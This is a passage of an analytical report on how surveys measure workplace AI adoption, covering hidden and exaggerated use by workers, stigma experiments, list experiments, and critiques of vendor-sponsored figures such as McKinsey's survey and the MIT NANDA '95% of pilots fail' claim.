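The most detailed evidence on who introduces AI at work comes from Germany. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 10,000 employees, conducted from July to December 2024. About 64% used AI tools at work at least occasionally, but only 20% did so "often" or "always". About a third of users said their employer had formally introduced the AI tool that was most important to them.

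| | Employer introduced the main tool | Employer did not introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users | About one-third | About two-thirds |
| Use AI rarely | 23% | 41% |
| Use AI sometimes | 32% | 35% |
| Use AI often or always | 45% | 23% |
| Frequent users per 100 employees | About 10 | About 10 |

The last row follows from the others. Informal users are half as likely as other users to use AI frequently, but there are twice as many of them, so they make up about half of all frequent users.

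Arntz and colleagues compared workers in the same occupations and industries who had similar personal and workplace characteristics. Formal users were about eight percentage points more likely to have had any job-related training in the past year. They also rated their gains in speed, quantity and quality of work 0.39 to 0.48 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, where the averages were around 2.

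The study doesn't establish that formal introduction causes these differences, as the researchers acknowledge. Employers may introduce AI where it is most useful, and people with the most to gain may ask for an official tool. When the researchers compared colleagues in the same workplace, the difference in training disappeared, which suggests that it depended on the kind of employer. The differences in frequency and perceived gains remained.

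"Informal" here describes who introduced a worker's main tool, not whether the employer approved it or knew of it. An informal user may also use other tools that the employer introduced. The 64% is also broad because it includes people who rarely use AI, and the examples ranged from ChatGPT to the translation service DeepL and the voice assistant Siri.

Arntz and colleagues contrast their finding that 64% of employees use AI with German firm surveys, which typically find that between 10% and 27% of firms do. The firm surveys seem to miss some official use as well as informal use. Formal users are only about 21% of employees (a third of 64%), but if half the staff in firms with official AI used it as their main tool, 43% of employees would have to work in such firms. Some of the surveys may be lower because they give small firms the same weight as large ones or define AI more narrowly, but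 this doesn't seem to explain all of the missing official use.

### Whether hidden use explains the gap

Allen thinks shadow AI is no longer a major reason for the differences between surveys. Early studies found that a good deal of workplace AI use happened without management's knowledge or approval, but by November 2025 executives in the SBU reported AI use at firms that account for 78% of employees. Allen reasons that, with reported use already this high, unreported use cannot be lowering the firm figures by much.

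Employees' accounts of their employers support this. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 49% of American employees said in August 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools. (Gallup's page also calls this a share of organisations, but it is a share of employees.) The figure is much closer to the SBU's 54% for language models than to the 34% obtained by weighting the BTOS's autumn rates by employment. Gallup's survey includes government employees, sets no two-week limit, and may count some people who mistake their colleagues' habits for company policy. Still, if employees can see that their organisation has adopted AI, hidden use does not explain why a BTOS respondent fails to report it.

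Simple probability makes the same point for large firms. A respondent needs to know of only one user to answer yes. If users are spread evenly,

chance of knowing at least one user = 1 − (1 − *u* × *k*)^*n*

where *u* is the share of workers who use AI, *k* is the chance that the respondent knows about any given user, and *n* is the number of colleagues whose work the respondent would normally hear about. With *u* at 35%, roughly the RPS's weekly rate in November 2025, the results are as follows.

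| Share of users the respondent knows about | 4 colleagues | 10 colleagues | 50 colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Half | 54% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| One in ten | 13% | 30% | 83% |

Around 30% of firms with 250 or more employees reported AI use to the Census Bureau that winter. Concealment alone could produce that rate only if the typical respondent heard about the work of just ten people and missed nine in ten of the AI users among them. The respondent's own AI use counts too. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, reports that just over 40% of senior leaders in Gallup's panel used AI at least a few times a week by early 2026, about twice the rate among employees without management duties.

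In practice, users are spread unevenly across firms because some firms ban AI and others have little use for it, and this lowers all the percentages in the table. But few large firms can have no users. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least 20% of workers use generative AI in more than 80% of occupations. At a rate of 20%, a firm of 250 people has 50 users. If its respondent answers no, they probably don't regard scattered use as the firm's own or know little about what other departments do.

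Allen's argument does not fully rule out unreported use, because the SBU's figures are also hard to explain without it. If 54% of employees work in firms that use language models and 41% of all workers use generative AI, then 76% of the staff in those firms must use it, unless some users work in firms whose executives report none. That seems too high for an average that includes warehouse staff and cleaners, so some executives probably do not know that their own staff use it.

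The BTOS supplement leaves more room for AI use that employers do not know about. Even when the Bureau asked directly about workers' tasks, respondents reported use in firms with only 41% of employees. If half the staff in those firms used AI every week, they would make up about 20% of all workers. To reach the RPS's 35%, a quarter of employees in the other firms would also have to be weekly users. That is entirely possible given how widely AI use has spread across occupations, but it would mean that respondents for many firms either did not know about their colleagues' use or did not think it worth reporting.

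According to Allen, 10–11% of firms answered "do not know" to the main BTOS question at the end of 2025. Even if all of those firms used AI, the national rate of AI use would have been only about 28% instead of 18%.

The person who answers a survey may also be unaware of AI use that the employer knows about. An accounts clerk who fills in the form for a large manufacturer may never have heard of the chatbot that the engineering department bought. On the evidence so far, this kind of ignorance and a narrow idea of what counts as business use probably lower the BTOS rate more than secrecy does. Asking an executive, an IT manager and a random group of employees in each firm the same questions could separate the three causes.

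### How much use stays invisible

Hidden use distorts measures of how much a firm uses AI (the intensive margin) far more than measures of whether it uses AI at all. If 350 people in a firm of 1,000 use AI, the employer needs to know about only one of them to report that the firm uses it. The other 349 could keep quiet without changing the adoption rate, but an estimate of how much the firm uses AI based on the employer's records would be far too low. The Ipsos and German figures suggest that an employer who looked only at its own tools would miss about half of the people who use AI for work, or half of the frequent users.

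Employers' estimates of how many of their staff use AI have the same problem. The British estimate that 30% of staff in AI-using firms use AI comes from the firms' own respondents, so it leaves out users those respondents don't know about. If the true share is higher, the gap between firm and worker surveys is somewhat smaller than it appears when calculated with the 30% figure.

Yes-or-no questions also miss most of the recent growth in AI use. Makridis followed more than 30,000 American employees in Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026, and the share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%. Since 2024, most of this growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, rather than from people starting to use AI.

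Firm surveys can also overstate growth in AI use when employers make informal use official. Suppose 300 people in a firm of 1,000 use AI on personal accounts, and the survey respondent reports that the firm does not use AI. The firm then buys a chatbot for everybody, the number of users rises to 400, and the respondent reports that the firm uses AI. The number of users has grown by a third, but in an employment-weighted survey the firm's contribution jumps from zero to 1,000 employees. If many firms do this at once, measured adoption will rise much faster than the number of people using AI.

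## Why workers understate or overstate their AI use

Workers can misreport their AI use to an employer, to a survey or to both, and each kind of misreporting affects different statistics.

| What the worker does | Effect on firm surveys | Effect on worker surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Hides AI use from the employer only | May be too low | None |
| Hides AI use from the employer and the survey | May be too low | Too low |
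| Pretends to the employer to use AI | May be too high | None |
| Pretends to the employer and the survey | May be too high | Too high |

Workers hiding their AI use from survey researchers could not explain the gap between worker and firm surveys. If workers were hiding it, the true share using AI would be even higher than the RPS suggests, and the real gap would be wider.

### Reasons to keep quiet at work

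Many workers worry about how using AI makes them look. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports on a poll of American workers by the marketing agency OutreachX, in which 48% of desk workers said they would be uncomfortable telling a manager that they had used AI for common tasks. The main reasons for hiding it were unclear rules and the fear of seeming lazy, less competent or like a cheat. In a survey by the workplace messaging company Slack, reported by Fortune (2024), 44% of people who used AI secretly were afraid that it would take their job.

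Outright bans affect fewer people than unclear rules do. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), a poll of 918 employed Americans in June 2026, found that 4% worked under a ban and another 4% had leaders who discouraged AI, while 28% could use AI but had no formal approval for it.

A worker may also keep quiet about using AI so that their employer doesn't raise their target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The idea comes from studies of Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target one year got a higher one the next, so managers held back output.

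Suppose an analyst has to write ten reports a week, and each takes four hours. With AI, each takes three. If she tells nobody, she finishes in 30 hours instead of 40 and has ten hours to herself. If she tells her manager, he raises the target to 13 reports, which take 39 hours, so she loses nine of her free hours each week. If she values those hours at $20 each, a one-time payment of $1,000 for sharing the method would make up for less than six weeks of the loss.

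The manager could promise to leave the target alone, but once he knows about the method he has every reason to break the promise. Martin Weitzman's 1980 model shows how much this weakens incentives. In the model, workers earn a bonus for every unit they produce above the target, and the next year's target rises by a fraction λ of the excess. If workers discount the future at a rate of *r* a year, the share of the bonus that still motivates them to produce one extra unit this year is

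*r* / (*r* + λ)

If *r* is 10% and λ is 50%, this share is 17%, so a $100 bonus motivates workers only as much as a $17 bonus would if the target never moved.

Some workers do keep the time AI saves them. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 full-time American workers by Novorésumé, which sells a CV-writing tool. Of the 86% who used AI for work, 47% had used it to finish tasks early and spent the remaining paid hours on personal activities, and 13% did so regularly. The ratchet effect would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary preference for leisure.

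The ratchet effect gives workers more reason to hide how fast they work than to hide that they use AI. The analyst can admit that she uses a chatbot for proofreading and still keep her ten hours. The effect should therefore distort what employers hear about time savings more than it distorts adoption rates. It gives workers no reason to lie in an anonymous survey unless they suspect that their employer will see the answers.

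### The penalty for admitting AI use

Workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI are often right. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether people expect this judgment and whether they face it in four preregistered experiments (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*). Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either generative AI or a conventional dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and were less willing to disclose which tool they had used.

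In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups.

The penalty for using AI depended on the task and on who was judging. In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well the candidate they chose performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. All of these participants judged strangers from a brief description, and Reif notes that the effects may be weaker among people who know each other.

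In an experiment in March and April 2026, Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI features, asked 961 American knowledge workers to evaluate the same email from a hypothetical colleague, with a short note on how the colleague had completed the work. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project if the note disclosed AI use. They also rated that colleague as "10x lazier", which is less dramatic than it sounds if hardly anyone thought the colleague lazy when the note did not disclose AI use. A rise from 2% to 20%, for example, would be tenfold.

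Atlassian's experiment compared colleagues who mentioned using AI with one who did not mention it, and some participants may have assumed that this colleague had used it too. The experiment therefore measures the penalty for mentioning AI, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to tell a manager. Participants were somewhat more likely to recommend a colleague who said that AI had supported the team and the client (51%) than one who said it had saved time (43%). Among participants whose own workplaces celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappeared. Atlassian sells AI tools and so has an interest in this result, but experiments with software engineers support it.

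*Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) adds that the experiment took place at a large Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted AI, and that the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had.

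Butler and colleagues ran an experiment on 447 engineers at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. Almost all the reviewers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. The AI label had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

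The two experiments with engineers fit together if the penalty depends mainly on whether the reviewer uses AI. Applying the Chinese company's penalties to Microsoft's mix of non-users and users gives an average penalty of

0.022 × 0.46 + 0.978 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

This is too small for the Microsoft experiment to detect. At 41% adoption, the same calculation gives 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Acar and colleagues found overall.

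The stigma should therefore fade as AI use spreads, though perhaps more slowly than this calculation implies. Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the label, and people who start using AI late may keep their low opinion of others who use it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona found that people trusted others less if those others disclosed using AI. The effect was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology.

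Stigma can also reduce AI use itself. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide who got more work at double the pay. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy. The rate fell to 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers gave up some accuracy to avoid looking dependent on AI, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. When workers avoid AI because they are being watched, a survey that records less use is correct.

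### What polls on concealment measure

Several polls find that around half of workers conceal their AI use, but the result depends heavily on the question asked. In a 2025 global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 61% of AI users had avoided revealing when they used it. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57% of employees in the same study admitted to concealing how they use AI.

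HR Grapevine reports a sample of more than 48,000 workers, but that figure includes people without jobs. Melbourne Business School puts the number of workers at more than 32,000. Answers also vary widely by country. The share who had presented AI-generated content as their own was 51% in KPMG's report on Australia (2025) and 87% in its report on China (2025).

Another widely repeated figure comes from the payroll company Gusto, whose *Is AI Coming for My Job?* reported that 45% of employees had used AI at work "without informing their manager". Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* described this as using AI without first asking the manager's permission. Someone whose employer allows AI may have no reason to ask permission or report each use, so neither description necessarily implies secrecy.

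| Sponsor of the poll | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in HR Grapevine | Concealing how they use AI at work | 57% |
| Gusto | Having used AI at work without informing their manager | 45% |
| OutreachX, in BetaNews | Having used AI without telling a manager | 45% |
| Atlassian | Being less than entirely transparent with managers and peers | Just over 20% |

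Gusto's 45% includes anyone who once used AI without mentioning it, even if they talked about AI openly for the rest of the year. Atlassian's figure is lower partly because it asked how openly people share their use, in a separate survey of 1,006 knowledge workers in April and May 2026. The figure suggests that most people are open about using AI despite the penalty Atlassian found in its experiment.

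Workers who don't mention their AI use aren't always hiding it. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100. The most common approach was to disclose AI use only if a client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually recognise AI use from the work itself, so many may have seen no need to mention it. Clients were much less confident that they could tell.

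People who admit in these polls that they hide their AI use from their manager have still told a pollster about it, so they would probably also say in the RPS that they use generative AI for their job. The polls therefore suggest that employers miss some AI use, but they give little reason to think that worker surveys do. EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* blurs this distinction by citing Gusto's 45% as evidence that employees are "underreporting" their AI use. The polls cannot count people who hide their AI use from both managers and pollsters, so researchers need other methods to find them.

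### Asking about other people

Surveys can instead ask people about their peers, because admitting someone else's behaviour is less embarrassing. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tried this with 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in *Underreporting of AI Use*. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The researchers argue that the two figures should be about the same if the respondents are typical of the student body. They attribute the difference largely to social desirability bias, and in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas says the true rate is probably close to 90%.

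To find out what caused the gap, the researchers described it to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* reports that many of them thought admitting to AI use would mean admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work. But at least one thought that a few heavy users had led everyone to overestimate how common AI use was. These explanations show that students find AI use embarrassing, but the second group knew no more than the original respondents about how many of their peers used AI.

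Students could easily be wrong about their peers. KQED points out that they often overestimate how many others drink heavily or take drugs. AI use is similarly visible on a campus where people talk about ChatGPT and leave it open on their laptops.

The wording of the question about peers may also have created part of the gap. KQED reports that 90% of respondents believed "the average student on campus" used AI, which is different from estimating that 90% of students use it. If 60% of students used AI and everybody knew this, all of them could truthfully say that the average student used it, and the survey would show 60% and 100%. Imas says that respondents also thought their peers used AI on more days a week than they did themselves, and this ambiguity does not explain that difference.

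A survey at Middlebury College avoided the problem by asking students what percentage of their peers used generative AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students estimated, on average, that 64.5% of their peers used it regularly, while 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The two questions covered slightly different kinds of use, but the answers were nowhere near 30 points apart.

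Results from Dartmouth College, cited in the same paper, suggest that the gap depends on how acceptable the use is. There, 66.4% of students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts, and they thought 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%. The figures alone don't show whether students are hiding their own use of AI to draft essays or overestimating their peers' use.

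The Chicago result is weak evidence that worker surveys miss a third of users, because students who submit AI-written essays may be breaking rules meant to make them learn, while most employers are paying for the finished work. Imas expects the opposite bias in workplaces that encourage AI, where workers would exaggerate their use.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets respondents report sensitive behaviour without revealing whether they personally have engaged in it. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements and says how many are true, without saying which ones. The other group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. The estimated share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true is

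mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

If the averages are 1.62 and 1.40, for example, the sensitive statement is true of about 22% of people.

The method relies on three assumptions, which *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which also uses it, lists. People must be assigned to groups at random, adding the sensitive statement must not change how they answer the others, and they must count the sensitive statement truthfully. People also lose their anonymity if every statement is true of them, because the highest possible count reveals all their answers. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

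The closest evidence on paid work comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. In July 2026 they surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on Prolific. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and gave the rest list experiments. One list included statements about starting a study without submitting it and about taking part in a study at a scheduled time.

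| Method | Share who had used AI on a study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| List experiment | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |

The three-point difference was not statistically significant. Anonymity makes the list estimate less precise, because variation in the answers to the harmless statements adds noise. Its interval is wider even though it comes from four times as many people. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between about −2 and +8 points, so the experiment is compatible with no concealment or with a good deal of it.

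Sehgal and colleagues also observed AI use directly, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with records of their Prolific work. They found that 68.4% had used it to help with a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those workers resembled the 408, at least 43% of all the surveyed workers had used AI on a study (63% of 68.4%), three times the list estimate.

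Forgetting is a more plausible main reason for this shortfall than concealment, because the list experiment should have removed much of the incentive to conceal AI use. The 408 people had averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, and only 1% of submissions involved AI assistance. The heaviest 5% of AI users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so everyone else averaged about seven, spread over as much as three years. Many people could have forgotten these, which anonymity can't correct, or thought them too trivial to count. The 408 may also have had more opportunities to use AI than the typical person surveyed.

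People conceal more when the question concerns clear misconduct. In a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates, Nguyen and Goto found that students hid AI-assisted cheating when asked directly (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, 2024). The difference was nearly threefold, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*. Most office workers have much less reason to hide an AI-drafted email from an anonymous survey, so the small difference on Prolific is probably a better guide to worker surveys than the large one among students.

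Even so, a list experiment on a random sample of employees would be worth running. It would need to be large and easy to understand, because *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, finds that such techniques can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

### Pressure to exaggerate

Employers who push staff to use AI give them a reason to exaggerate their use. In Omni Calculator's poll, 26% of workers said their leaders strongly encouraged AI, and another 4% said they had to use it. About 10% had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves, including 2% who had done this many times. The overall share was 18% among team leads and 5% among employees without management duties. In the OutreachX poll, 25% of workers admitted to exaggerating their AI skills.

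This kind of pretence probably has little effect on adoption rates in worker surveys. Only 19% of the people in Omni Calculator's poll had not used AI for work in the past 30 days, so most of those who pretended to use AI for one task probably did use it for others. Even if one in ten of the non-users also lied in an anonymous survey, the reported rate would rise by only about two percentage points. Pretending to use AI could have a larger effect on firm surveys by misleading the executives who answer them.

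Some workers also let their employer believe they use AI for tasks they do without it. In the same poll, 26% had avoided or refused to use AI for a task without telling their manager or team. Senior leaders were the most likely to have done so, at 40%, although they were also the most likely to use AI daily. An employer who assumes that everyone with an approved tool uses it whenever they can will therefore overestimate how much work is done with AI.

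Targets and rankings could distort measures of how much people use AI more than measures of whether they use it. If a company ranks its programmers by the number of tokens they use (the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure and price usage), a programmer can move up the ranking by having an AI agent rewrite the same file ten times. A survey would correctly count this person as an AI user, but the number of tokens would be a poor measure of how much useful work the AI had done.

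### How the balance may have changed

Workers probably now have less reason to hide their AI use and more reason to admit or exaggerate it. In Slack's 2024 survey, 43% of secret users said their company did not encourage AI. In Omni Calculator's June 2026 poll, 30% of workers said their leaders encouraged or required AI, while 8% said their leaders discouraged or banned it. The two polls used different questions and respondents, so they can't show how quickly attitudes changed. But the lack of a penalty at Microsoft and the openness in Atlassian's survey also suggest that AI use becomes easier to admit as it becomes normal.

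If workers have become more candid about using AI, surveys of them overstate the growth in use. In the RPS, reported weekly use rose from 28.2% in 2024 to 39.2% in 2026, an increase of 39%. If only 79% of users admitted using AI in 2024, which is the ratio of the direct estimate to the list estimate on Prolific, and 95% did in 2026, true use would have risen from 35.7% to 41.3%, an increase of 16%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how candid RPS respondents were in either year.

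Changes in candour are much less likely to explain the fall of almost five points in the RPS rate by August 2026. About one in ten people who would have admitted using AI in the spring would have had to deny it by the summer, when more employers were encouraging its use than discouraging it.

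## Surveys paid for by AI vendors and consultancies

Many of the best-known figures on AI at work come from companies that sell AI tools, advice about AI or protection against its risks. A sponsor can get a convenient number without falsifying anything, because ordinary decisions about how to conduct a survey can change the result considerably.

### Where a sponsor's choices move the result

The sponsor chooses a sampling frame, the list of people it can invite. A software company may use its own customers, who already buy technology. Or it may hire an online panel, a firm that keeps a pool of paid respondents, and screen out anyone with no say in technology purchases. A consultancy may write to executives it already knows, many of them at large firms. All three lists probably contain a higher share of AI users than a random sample of businesses would.

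The people on the list then decide whether to answer. If those at firms that use AI are four times as likely to respond as the others, the survey will show 80% adoption when the true rate is 50%.

The definition of use matters too, since one that includes "exploring" AI can count a firm that has only held a meeting about it. Weights correct only the imbalances that the sponsor chooses to correct, so a survey weighted by country can still have far too many chief executives. The sponsor also chooses which result to put in the headline, possibly from dozens. Unless it publishes the questionnaire, readers can't tell which results it left out or whether earlier questions influenced later answers.

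### Who answered McKinsey's survey

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check some of these choices. McKinsey ran the survey online in May and June 2026, and 36% of its 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The share reporting regular AI use in at least one business function was 89%.

The respondents were unrepresentative of workers in general. Respondent counts for individual questions show that at least 1,490 of them (87%) used AI in their own jobs, compared with 45.2% of American workers in the RPS that quarter. Of those 1,490, 44% were top executives and another 28% were other executives or senior managers. About a quarter of the whole sample worked in technology or professional services. Nearly a third (552 people) had also completed the 2025 survey, and people who answer repeated surveys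 about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are.

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to global GDP. This stops a small economy with many respondents from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for the surplus of executives and large firms. The weighting also barely changes the headline figure. Without it, 1,521 of the 1,719 respondents, or 88.5%, reported regular use.

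The same survey could have supported very different headlines.

| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regular AI use in at least one function | 89% |
| AI use in three or more functions | 56% |
| AI use that has reached the scaling phase across the enterprise | About 39% |
| Some positive effect of AI on earnings | 37% |
| At least 5% of earnings due to AI, and "significant" value from it | 6% |

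The 39% of organisations that had got past the trial stage make up 44% of those using AI. The other 56%, a majority of the "nearly nine in ten", were still experimenting or running pilots.

McKinsey's definition of use has changed several times since 2017. In 2024 the firm asked whether an organisation had adopted AI in at least one function, and from 2025 it asked about regular use. The stricter wording should have lowered the rate, but it rose from 78% to 88%. Real growth or a change in who answered must have outweighed the effect of the new wording, and readers can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

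The earnings figure is respondents' judgement about earnings before interest and taxes, with no comparison to what their organisation would have earned without AI. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in how readers interpret it. Tinkoff is a global leader of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, and a survey in which nearly everyone uses AI but few profit from it gives readers a reason to hire consultants. Tinkoff and colleagues say that "high performers", the 6% in the last row of the table, are much more likely than others to redesign their workflows around AI. But there are only 92 of them, and the same people reported both the redesign and the profits, so enthusiasm for AI may have led some to report both.

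### How much of the gap comes from firm size

McKinsey's figure is 69 points above the 19.8% that the U.S. Census Bureau found for early May 2026. Part of the gap comes from McKinsey counting people while the Bureau counts firms, rather than from bias. Large firms have more people who can answer, so the Bureau's employment-weighted rate is the fairer comparison.

The Bureau's rates by firm size were 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% for larger ones. If all firms with fewer than 100 employees shared a single rate, it would have to be about 19.5% to match the national figure. These three rates give an approximate employment-weighted rate of 31%.

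McKinsey's sample could lean further towards AI users than American employment does, because of the large technology companies in it. A deliberately generous calculation allows for this. The highest rate among large firms in any one sector seems to be in Information, which includes software and media, where Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports that 77% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. Suppose that rate held for every respondent at a billion-dollar organisation, and that everyone else worked at a firm with the 37% rate of large firms in general. The expected result would be

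0.36 × 77% + 0.64 × 37% ≈ 51%

| Measure | Rate | Part of the 69-point gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS as published | 19.8% | |
| BTOS weighted by employment | About 31% | 11 points |
| BTOS with generous assumptions about McKinsey's sample | About 51% | 32 points |
| McKinsey | 89% | |

Firm size and the unit of analysis therefore explain between a sixth and a little under half of the gap. The upper figure is probably too high, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the employment-weighted rate at only 60–70% among very large firms in the three sectors that use AI most. The calculation also treats McKinsey's respondents as if they all worked in the US.

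It would be wrong to attribute the other 38 to 58 points to McKinsey's interests, because the Atlanta Fed, which sells no AI, got a figure much closer to McKinsey's than to the Census Bureau's. In November 2025 it asked American executives about a list of technologies and found that 78% of employees worked at organisations using AI. If nothing else differed between the two surveys, people at AI-using organisations would need to be only 2.3 times as likely as others to answer McKinsey's survey to turn 78% into 89%. Half a year of real growth in AI use would lower that ratio.

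The Atlanta Fed's result suggests that asking executives, and asking them about specific kinds of AI or business functions, raises the reported rate more than McKinsey's sponsorship does. It does not prove that the executives are right. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would inflate both surveys.

### Sellers of AI tools and sellers of security

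Use.AI sells access to many AI models through one interface, so it benefits if people regard AI-assisted work as normal. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports on Use.AI's July 2026 survey of 7,200 adults in the US, the UK, the rest of Europe and Latin America. Of the respondents, 46% would not disclose that AI had contributed to work under their own name, and 54% thought other people should disclose it. Use.AI's press release did not give the sampling method or margin of error.

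The two percentages don't show a contradiction between what people expect of others and what they do themselves, though The Next Web says they do. They add up to 100, so nobody would be inconsistent if the 54% who want others to disclose AI use all disclose their own, and the other 46% neither disclose it nor expect others to. At the other extreme, all of the 46% who don't disclose their AI use could want others to disclose theirs. Only a table showing how the same people answered both questions could show how many are inconsistent.

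High figures for unapproved AI use help security companies sell software that detects it. In November 2025 the cybersecurity company UpGuard reported that more than 80% of workers used AI tools their employer had not approved. That may be true of the people it asked, but a security survey could count workers as unapproved users even if they were allowed to use AI without formal approval, as 28% of workers were in Omni Calculator's poll.

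### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

High failure rates can also help sell something. The most famous one comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), who wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI. The report was published by Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Newspapers turned the finding into a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes how traders took it as evidence against AI as a whole, although the research did not quite show that.

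The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The fieldwork ran from January to June 2025. The 95% figure seems to come from a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
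|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never piloted a task-specific tool. Wiblin, in a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that 5 of every 20 organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, or 25%. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objects that the chart leaves unclear whether each percentage refers to all organisations or only to those at the previous stage. The figures in the study's text strongly suggest all organisations, because Challapally and colleagues put the pilot-to-implementation rate for chatbots at about 83%, which is close to 40 divided by 50. The same division for task-specific tools gives Wiblin's 25%.

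The chart also shows that 40% of organisations had successfully implemented a chatbot, which contradicts the claim of "zero return" for 95%. Challapally and colleagues largely set this aside, arguing that chatbots improve individual productivity rather than profits.

The researchers also define success inconsistently. Beside the chart, a tool is successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. They acknowledge that six months may be too short. They report that large firms took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so some projects that were on schedule may have counted as failures.

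The share of firms counted as getting a return from AI depends heavily on the threshold researchers use. McKinsey's figure is 37% for any positive effect on earnings and 6% for a large one. An October 2025 Wharton report found that about 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. These studies used different samples, but the choice of threshold alone could explain much of the difference.

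Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1% to 16%. Three successes in about ten pilots would give a range of roughly 7% to 65% for the success rate among pilots. Neither range accounts for whether the organisations recruited for interviews about AI resemble organisations in general.

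The report treats hidden use just as loosely. Challapally and colleagues write that 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. But their chart labels the second figure as the share of *employees* who regularly use such tools. The two measures are very different, since one regular user is enough to count a company in the 90%.

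Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, found no support for the 95% figure in the report. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he notes that the interviewers had a question about return on investment, but the report doesn't give the answers. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

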